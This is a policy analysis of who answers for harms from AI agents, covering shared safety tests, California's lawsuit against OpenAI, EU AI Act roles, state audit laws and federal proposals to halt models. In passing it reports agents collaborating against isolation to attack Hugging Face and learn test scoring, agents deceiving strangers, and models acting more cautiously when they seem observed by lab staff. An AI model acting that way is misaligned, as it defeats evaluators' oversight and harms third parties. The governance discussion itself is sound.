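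This definition works best if somebody has set limits beforehand. An agent that contacts strangers after being told not to has plainly breached a limit. If the instructions do not restrict internet use, as Anthropic said of AISI's prompts, people may disagree about whether the agent breached anything. AISI counted the actions as outside the scope of its test. That seems right for inventing people to deceive a stranger, but a written limit would have avoided the argument.

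The recommended tasks pass Rettig's test, since an organisation knows how to notify a victim or preserve a log. But when a developer and an evaluator share a safety test, each may expect the other to warn the target, like the bystanders in the volunteer's dilemma. Their contract could require whoever discovers an incident to warn the target immediately and then tell the other party. That rule would also cover an incident like January's, which the developer found in its records months later.

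OpenAI promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other AI companies to strengthen shared practices, and on 12 October AISI set out how it would work with industry and others to develop technical practices. Both plans are ways to meet a duty to organise. Neither specifies what an engineer should check before the next test, but the participants could agree on a standard division of the work, so that a small evaluator doesn't have to negotiate a new one with every developer.

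### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued over several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and models, including the July attack on Hugging Face (*People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*). According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people with its public statements about safety.

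The state thus seeks to hold the developer responsible for its own precautions and statements, though the state still has to prove its claims. OpenAI attributed the separate incident involving Irregular to an outside evaluator's misconfiguration, but it can't do the same for the Hugging Face attack, which came out of its internal testing.

A ruling on the attack might therefore leave open how much a developer must do when someone else runs the test. If the court held that a developer must ensure adequate safeguards and monitoring whenever anyone tests its dangerous models, the ruling would also affect tests run by partners. If the court relied only on OpenAI's control of its own systems, developers and evaluators would still have to settle the question in their contracts. The claim about misleading statements depends less on who ran a test, because a company that promises the public careful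 testing can be held to that promise even if it hires another firm to test.

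## The EU AI Act: duties assigned by role

European legislators tried to set companies' duties in advance with the AI Act, whereas California wants a court to decide what OpenAI should have done before an attack. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It defines several roles and gives each a list of duties, so a company that knows its role can look up its share of the work.

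*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes three main roles. The provider of a general-purpose model develops a model that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The provider of an AI system offers a finished product under its own name, often built on someone else's model. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer or a hospital might.

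### What each role requires

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, and show the documents on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The provider must also comply with copyright law, publish a summary of its training data, and give information about the model to the firms that build on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these firms need to understand the model to meet their own obligations.

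Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice details these duties and requires companies that follow it to always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

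Most of a provider's duties apply only if its system is "high-risk". This category includes safety components of certain products, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and the administration of justice. Article 16, most of which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires the provider to run a quality management system, keep technical documents and logs, register the system, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For hiring systems, the provider makes this assessment itself. Providers of high-risk systems must also correct any faults they find later.

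The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they think a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell their workers before using such a system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

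Nearly all of these duties pass Rettig's test, because an employer knows how to keep a log or inform its staff. It can be harder to know when a duty has been met. High-risk systems must be accurate, for example, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy requires a standard for correct answers, which many tasks for AI agents lack. Two sensible recruiters may rank the same applicants differently, so a provider can measure how often its agent agrees with a recruiter without learning how often the agent is right.

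### When a company changes roles

A company can take on a provider's duties without building an AI system itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if the company puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that bought a general-purpose assistant to write emails and then used it to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

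The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, it must still give the new provider technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. But the original provider, which knows the system best, can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

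A general-purpose system may still be classified as high-risk even if its provider rules out high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which the provider must exclude such uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

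The rules for changing a general-purpose model differ from those for changing a system. The European Commission does not automatically treat a company that modifies such a model as its provider. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, which the modification must exceed. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. A firm that used 10^22 operations to adapt the model to recruitment would reach only one two-thousandth of that threshold.

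The threshold is easy to apply because a firm can usually estimate how much computing power it used. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize rules based on computing power or model size, which are easy for regulators to measure but often poor indicators of the harm a particular use may cause.

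### A hiring agent and the companies behind it

Suppose a software firm builds an agent that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk. It uses a third company's online tool to check applicants' professional licences. A hospital buys the agent to recruit nurses. Once all the relevant duties apply, the Act will divide the work as follows.

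| Task | Model company | Software firm | Tool supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | The model and its systemic risks | The whole agent, before selling it | No duty under these articles | Effects on personal data, where data protection law requires it |
| Document | Training, testing and limitations | Design, risks and instructions | Whatever its agreement with the software firm specifies | Logs, for at least six months |
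| Monitor | The model after release | The agent in use | Only as agreed | The agent in its own recruitment |
| Report | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Serious incidents, to a national authority | Only as agreed | Serious incidents, to the software firm first and then to the authority |

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. A private hospital may therefore have fewer duties than a public one. An ordinary private employer doesn't have this duty, even if it uses the same agent as a public body to hire the same kind of staff.

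The model company's duties do little to protect the nurses from unfair hiring, which is not one of the four dangers in the code of practice. The company must also look for other systemic risks, but it could reasonably think that errors in one hospital's recruitment are not systemic. So the software firm has to find out whether the model ranks applicants fairly, relying partly on what the model company tells it.

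Suppose the tool supplier updates its software after the software firm has finished its assessment. The new version sometimes confuses people with the same name, and the agent rejects a qualified nurse because someone else lost a licence. The software firm is responsible for the whole agent, including the tool. The hospital must monitor the agent, but its staff may see only a low score. The supplier could have tested the new version before releasing it, or warned its customers, but the Act's lists do not directly require it to do either.

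Article 25 relies on a contract to fill this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or component must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that the article covers the companies that operate high-risk systems and their suppliers. A good agreement would require the tool supplier to announce every update two weeks in advance and provide a test version, rather than only supply a manual.

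Gardhouse and colleagues think tool suppliers may be the hardest case of the problem of many hands in AI. Agents depend heavily on tools, but a tool supplier is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary standard contract terms, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt these would produce enough cooperation.

Even this contractual duty has exceptions. If the licence checker were free, open-source software, its developers wouldn't need an agreement with the software firm. This is reasonable, since volunteers who publish code can't negotiate with everyone who uses it. But the software firm would then have to watch for changes by itself.

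An agent may also choose its own tools. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes agents that look for a suitable online service while working on a task. The software firm can't sign an agreement in advance with a supplier it has never heard of. It could restrict the agent to an approved list of tools. The firm would then know which suppliers to contact, but the agent would be less flexible.

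The division changes again if the hospital connects the tool itself. If the software firm's assessment didn't foresee the connection, and it affects whether the agent meets the Act's requirements, the hospital has substantially modified the agent and becomes its provider. A recruitment manager who clicks "connect" may not know this. If the modification isn't substantial, the hospital keeps its lighter duties as a deployer, and nobody has assessed the agent and the tool together.

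These articles also make no one responsible for warning a tool's other customers about a mistake. Other firms may use the same licence checker in agents that screen tenants or approve loans. A firm that discovers the mistake must report it to an authority if it amounts to a serious incident, but the articles do not require it to tell the other firms, which may keep using the faulty version until they find the mistake themselves.

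### Where engineers think their own part ends

Companies carry out these duties through their staff, who may not think the work is theirs. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The interviews covered questions from published guidelines for responsible AI, such as how a system might harm people. The engineers often thought answering these questions was beyond their power or ability, or not their responsibility. Many believed the work belonged to whoever handled the software before or after them.

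Building software from ready-made modules, as engineers now do, encourages this attitude. A module is useful because its author doesn't need to know what every customer will do with it. Someone who writes a program for matching names may never learn that a hospital is using it to reject nurses.

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see who is involved or what they are doing. The hospital knows the software firm and may know which model the agent uses, but it probably doesn't know where the licence checker gets its data. Widder and Nafus explain why an engineer might not look further along the chain, but because of this horizon, even looking might not help.

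Later work suggests that both problems have persisted. Neumann and Singh argue that a company can usually see only the parts of a system that it manages, and that publishing a model's internal workings doesn't reveal what other firms have added around it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart the connections by using a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, but their map is incomplete because many contracts are private. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on public information to trace the hiring agent's suppliers either.

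In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an adviser to companies that use high-risk systems describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception. This is one adviser's impression of clients, not a survey, but it resembles what the engineers told Widder and Nafus, except that here the system's user leaves the work to its maker.

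Widder and Nafus's interviews suggest that a company needs to tell particular people which of its legal duties are theirs, since many engineers will otherwise assume that a question about harm is for someone else. But the interviews were about voluntary guidelines, so they don't show that the Act's roles will fail. An engineer may take a question more seriously when the law requires her employer to answer it.

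### Whether roles divide the work well

Because the Act assigns duties by role, an inspector can get the logs from the hospital and the technical documents from the software firm without first working out whose mistake caused the harm. Assigning duties this way can also give a task to one company that can do it for everyone. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues think a model company can prevent its model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than all the firms that build on the model could.

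Legislators still need a principle for assigning tasks to roles. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) bases its account partly on control, foreseeability and benefit. These are the kind of moral premises that Schulz calls a distributive scheme, and in the hiring example they point to different parties. The supplier controls the tool, the model company can best foresee how the model will fail, and the hospital benefits from cheaper recruitment. The hospital can therefore know what the Act requires of it and still object that the supplier should do more.

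A common objection is that real companies don't fit the roles. Cen and colleagues observe that many organisations have several at once, such as a cloud company that also trains models and sells applications. This is inconvenient, but such a company can follow the list of duties for each role. It is worse when a company doesn't realise its role has changed, as in the example of the recruitment manager's click.

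Another objection is that no list can give a company knowledge it doesn't have. Reed and colleagues describe three ways a risk can stay hidden from the organisation that uses an AI system. A supplier may keep the risk secret for commercial reasons, the supplier may not have noticed it, or it may arise only when several components work together. The duties to share information help mainly with the first, because a supplier can't disclose a risk it doesn't know about.

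Neumann and Singh illustrate the third with a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and a third writes a crisis response. The employee is only having a bad day, but he becomes the subject of a formal report. Testing each component separately might not have revealed the problem, because it developed as information passed from one component to the next.

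The Act partly answers this objection by making one company, the system's provider, responsible for the finished product, since that company can test all the components together before selling it. Gardhouse and colleagues reply that to carry out this duty, the provider also needs timely information and the technical means to monitor the agent or override its actions. A duty on all the suppliers to consult one another, like the one in Australian safety law, would also help, because the tool supplier would have to ask what its update might affect.

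Wang and colleagues object to regulating general-purpose models at all. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and rank job applicants, and these uses raise such different concerns that rules for the model are bound to be shallow. They would rather regulate each use and everything that contributes to its risks. This is convincing for hiring, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems already take much the same approach. It is less convincing for a model that can break into computers, because the danger may appear during the developer's tests, before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

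Enforcing these duties requires enough staff to check whether companies have performed them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, while the independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people to implement the Act. Senior technical staff at the office earned between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AISI.

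### Which duties apply and how the Commission has used its powers

In July 2026 legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so most of the table for the hiring agent describes the future.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
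| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with listed purposes, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as toys and medical devices |

The last two dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* and also apply to deployers. So in December 2026, only the model company in the example has any of the table's AI-specific duties. The hospital must already follow discrimination and data protection laws, but the Act doesn't yet require it to keep the agent's logs, or require the software firm to assess the agent.

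The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission began in late August by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One was about safety, including outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

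The AI Office supervises model providers and the systems they build on their own models. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the hiring agent has a fault, the AI Office could therefore question the model company about the model, while a national authority questions the software firm about everything else. If the model company had built the agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent.

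The Commission used stronger language in response to the incidents of 2026. On 11 September, a spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and added that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office's next known step came on 6 November, when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had been involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that formal investigations were possible.

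Each company has to report its own incidents, but none has to combine the reports into an overall picture. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office could do this by pooling information that the Act already requires companies to collect. The Office would still miss some cases because, as Virkkunen noted, companies sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. Anthropic, for instance, didn't learn of its January incident until August, so it could not have reported it earlier.

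## Independent audits of AI developers: who checks, who pays and who can stop a release

As of December 2026, no American law requires the developers of the most capable AI models to let an outsider audit their safety work. Illinois will be the first state to require it, from January 2028. California has passed two laws about the auditors themselves, and several bills in Congress would introduce audits nationally. The European Union relies on its own AI Office to supervise model companies, while these American plans give much of the checking to private organisations. Somebody has to decide what standard the auditor applies, who hires it, and what happens if it finds something alarming.

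### What Illinois requires of developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It must also follow the framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law otherwise closely resembles those of California and New York, neither of which requires an audit.

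The developer largely sets the standard for its own audit. Its framework must cover ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and no official has to approve them. Suppose one company promises to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge for six weeks but stops after four, while another promises two days and keeps its promise. The auditors may criticise only the first company, although it tested far more thoroughly.

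The developer also picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. However, the audit rules don't prevent a developer from replacing its auditor the next year because it disliked the report, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. By then it must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. The officials may also ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too. The auditor doesn't have to tell the state anything directly, even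 if it finds an urgent danger.

The act gives nobody the power to stop a release on safety grounds. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2%. From January 2027, a large developer also can't operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement about its owners and contacts and paying a fee. This is a paperwork requirement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

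### What California requires of auditors

California's SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must publish the criteria for this status by January 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify. Developers may pay these organisations at market rates but don't have to hire one.

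A companion law, AB 1405, sets basic rules for a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives its text and earlier versions. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. They can't audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone to an audit who had a responsible job in the audited work during the previous year. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final law only stops individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

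Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to forward it to the state. The report must state the audit's limitations, including any part of the agreed scope the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
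|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who sets the standard? | Mostly the developer | The auditor proposes methods, and the state sets criteria for auditors | Recognised industry standards, where they exist |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The audited company |
| What does the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary | Not specified | Not specified, but the auditor must report gaps |
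| Who gets the report on the company? | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | Not specified | The audited company |
| Can the auditor or the state use the law to block an unsafe release? | No | No | No |

Illinois requires AI developers to be audited but doesn't license the auditors. California regulates auditors, though its developers don't have to hire one. A developer could use a California-approved auditor for its Illinois audit, but Illinois requires only that the auditor have proven competence and staff or contractors who understand the safety of frontier models.

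### What an outside investigator depends on

METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

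To reach a conclusion like this, an outsider has to study what the agents wrote, and the developer usually holds those records. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take one person about 1,170 hours, or six people nearly five 40-hour weeks. An investigator with less time has to read a sample or let software search the rest, and either method can miss things. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one of its four incidents.

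An investigation's findings depend partly on its terms, including how long the investigators can stay and which questions they may ask. Illinois settles only some of these terms for its audits and sets no minimum length. The auditor must assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, but doesn't have to test the models or work out why an agent misbehaved. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

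The act refers to materials and doesn't mention interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. This is an exaggeration, since METR's conclusions could hardly have come from interviews alone, but an employee can quickly tell an auditor which documents to read.

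Auditors who spend a long time among employees may become reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo imagines evaluators with a company badge going to staff drinks on Fridays, and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, partly supports this worry. It found that teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, though some of those factories may have improved since the previous visit. Rotating the auditors would reduce the danger, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

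Redactions are also contentious. Anthropic can require them in its embedded evaluators' reports, but Chiodo thinks a company that starts by reserving such a right has already lost "in terms of safety". Yet a report that explained how to break into a company's computers would help attackers. A regulator could read the full version and check whether the public one was fair, but Illinois lets developers redact the copy they give officials too.

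Payment also affects how freely an investigator can report. METR said in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they had given it free access to models and computing credits. An unpaid investigator has no fee to lose, but it still depends on the developer for future access, so a charity has some of the same reasons as a commercial auditor to soften its criticism.

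Even an auditor with a good contract may not see how a model normally behaves. In August, the non-profit Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be, as Krywko describes. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. An auditor could compare its own tests with records of ordinary use, if its contract gives it access to both.

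### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether auditors behave differently when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Their two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), covered 473 of these plants.

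The existing audit system worked badly. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs, but the true figure was about 59%. They must therefore have wrongly cleared at least 52% of plants. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit.

The researchers chose about half the plants at random and made several changes to their audits at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that it couldn't choose a lenient one, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements shortly afterwards, and the auditor didn't know in advance which ones they would check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

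Auditors at these plants were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants also reduced pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

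The experiment can't show which change made auditors more honest, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The repeat measurements alone might have been enough, since auditors who expect to be caught have a good reason not to invent readings. Or auditors may have become honest because plants could no longer fire them. To separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, the researchers would have needed eight groups, one for each combination, with only about 59 plants in each.

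Evidence from bond ratings suggests that changing who pays can matter without the other changes. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares ratings from before and after 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead of the investors who buy them. The paper reports that Standard & Poor's ratings had been lower than those of Moody's, which already charged issuers, and rose to match them after the switch.

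The Gujarat reforms are harder to copy for AI audits than for chimney readings. The state set a numerical limit on particulates, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney a week later. An auditor in Illinois will have to judge whether a company has substantially followed a document it wrote itself. Two honest auditors could disagree about that, so conflicting results would be weaker evidence that either had been careless. Few people are qualified to do the work, and choosing at random among three audit firms achieves little if two of them already advise the developer.

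Some of the reforms would still be practical. A state could collect a fee from each large developer and pay the auditors itself. Illinois already plans to charge these companies for the cost of administering its act, so it would not need a new kind of tax. A state could also hire a second team to recheck a few questions in each audit that have a definite answer, such as whether the company ran a promised test before releasing a model.

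### Private auditors with a government licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private organisations in regulating AI. Governments would set the required results, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would oversee the regulators and could withdraw their licences. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules that keep up with AI, and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

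The AI governance non-profit Fathom has a similar plan, which would be voluntary for developers. Those that took part would need a certificate from a licensed verification organisation and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl quotes Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, as saying that such organisations could "insulate the facts" from politics.

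Scholl's main objection draws on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to assess the bundles. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government approval, as Fathom's organisations would. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while any punishment for bad ratings was years away and unlikely to destroy the agency. Scholl expects AI auditors to do the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and price.

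Research supports his claim about competition. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained business, ratings from the two established agencies rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

Letting a developer choose among auditors can do harm even if all of them are honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving an unsafe developer, independently of the others. If the developer asks n auditors and can use any approval it gets, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9^n.

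| Auditors the developer can ask | Chance that at least one approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |

If the state picked one auditor at random, the chance would stay at 10% regardless of the number of auditors. Illinois requires developers to publish each audit report within 30 days, which makes it harder to discard an unfavourable one. But a developer can still ask several auditors how they would interpret its framework before hiring one.

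A government can revoke an auditor's licence, but Scholl argues that penalties in auditing tend to be small, citing the $745,000 fine paid by the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange. Governments have also avoided closing large accounting firms because so few are left. Under Fathom's plan, Scholl notes, the only serious penalty an auditor can impose on a developer is to refuse certification, which also cuts off the auditor's own income. Hadfield and Clark's version partly avoids this problem, since a private regulator could fine a developer without losing it as a customer.

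Random assignment would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that paying auditors more when repeat checks confirm their findings could preserve some of that competition, by letting them compete on accuracy instead of for customers. This would reward better methods only where the checkers could tell who was right, so it would work better for a specific test than for a general verdict that a company is safe.

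Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict audits. A firm that buys an AI model to write software may prefer fewer restrictions, since much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. A building's buyer, by contrast, wants it to meet the fire code because she could be inside during a fire. The same difference weakens the comparison with financial audits, where the investors who use the reports can lose their own money.

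Fathom's plan lost most of its force on the way to becoming law in California. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. In an early version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that failed. If a certified developer was sued, the court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under a later version, a state commission would have developed audit standards, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes audits against both legal requirements and an "advanced safety standard".

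Legislators dropped both the presumption and the commission. Under the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can present its audit as evidence of care, but the injured person doesn't start at a disadvantage. Compared with Fathom's original plan, the law reduces the dangers Scholl describes but also gives developers less incentive to pay for an audit.

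In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for a different division of the work, with binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Private auditors could still do the testing, but neither they nor the developers would decide what counts as safe enough. Officials would then need the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark think they lack. They could get some of it from auditors, much as the Dutch court took its emissions target from climate scientists.

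### Who could stop a release

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 calls for companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise by ignoring an auditor's warning would not be violating a law.

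Several proposals in Congress would let the government intervene. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June. The Act would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

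Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could block certain releases and a company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

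Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. It would require outside evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could then stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

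| Proposal | Who would check | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor | Only the company |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Independent auditors | The secretary of commerce |
| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | The government, subject to a challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the government | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |

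Anthropic's draft specifies whom the evaluator must warn and by when, which Illinois leaves out. The evaluator's duty to warn also doesn't depend on the developer's willingness to pass on bad news. The evaluator still has to judge what counts as imminent, and 72 hours is a long time for some dangers. In July, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute stopped every run within an hour of discovering that their agents were targeting real people. An evaluator who saw something similar should warn the developer at once, whatever the legal deadline.

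The order of steps determines who is harmed by delay. Under an emergency order, the company must take the model out of use first and can contest the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until a judge acts, unless the company withdraws it. If the evaluator takes three days to report, the department four to prepare its case and the judge seven to decide, a dangerous model could remain in use for two weeks after someone recognised the danger. But if the evaluator is wrong, an emergency order could shut down a service that hospitals and businesses depend on, whereas going to a judge first gives the company a chance to show the error before the service stops. A law could reduce both risks by allowing a short emergency pause that ends automatically unless a judge extends it.

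Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could include the audit duty in Illinois. The draft's reporting rule is stricter than anything in the Illinois audit rules, but its conditions for stopping a model are narrow, and Anthropic would be one of the companies it regulated. The coalition that wrote to the Senate opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Illinois already allows its agency to let developers comply with federal rules instead, if those rules are at least roughly as strict and include independent audits.

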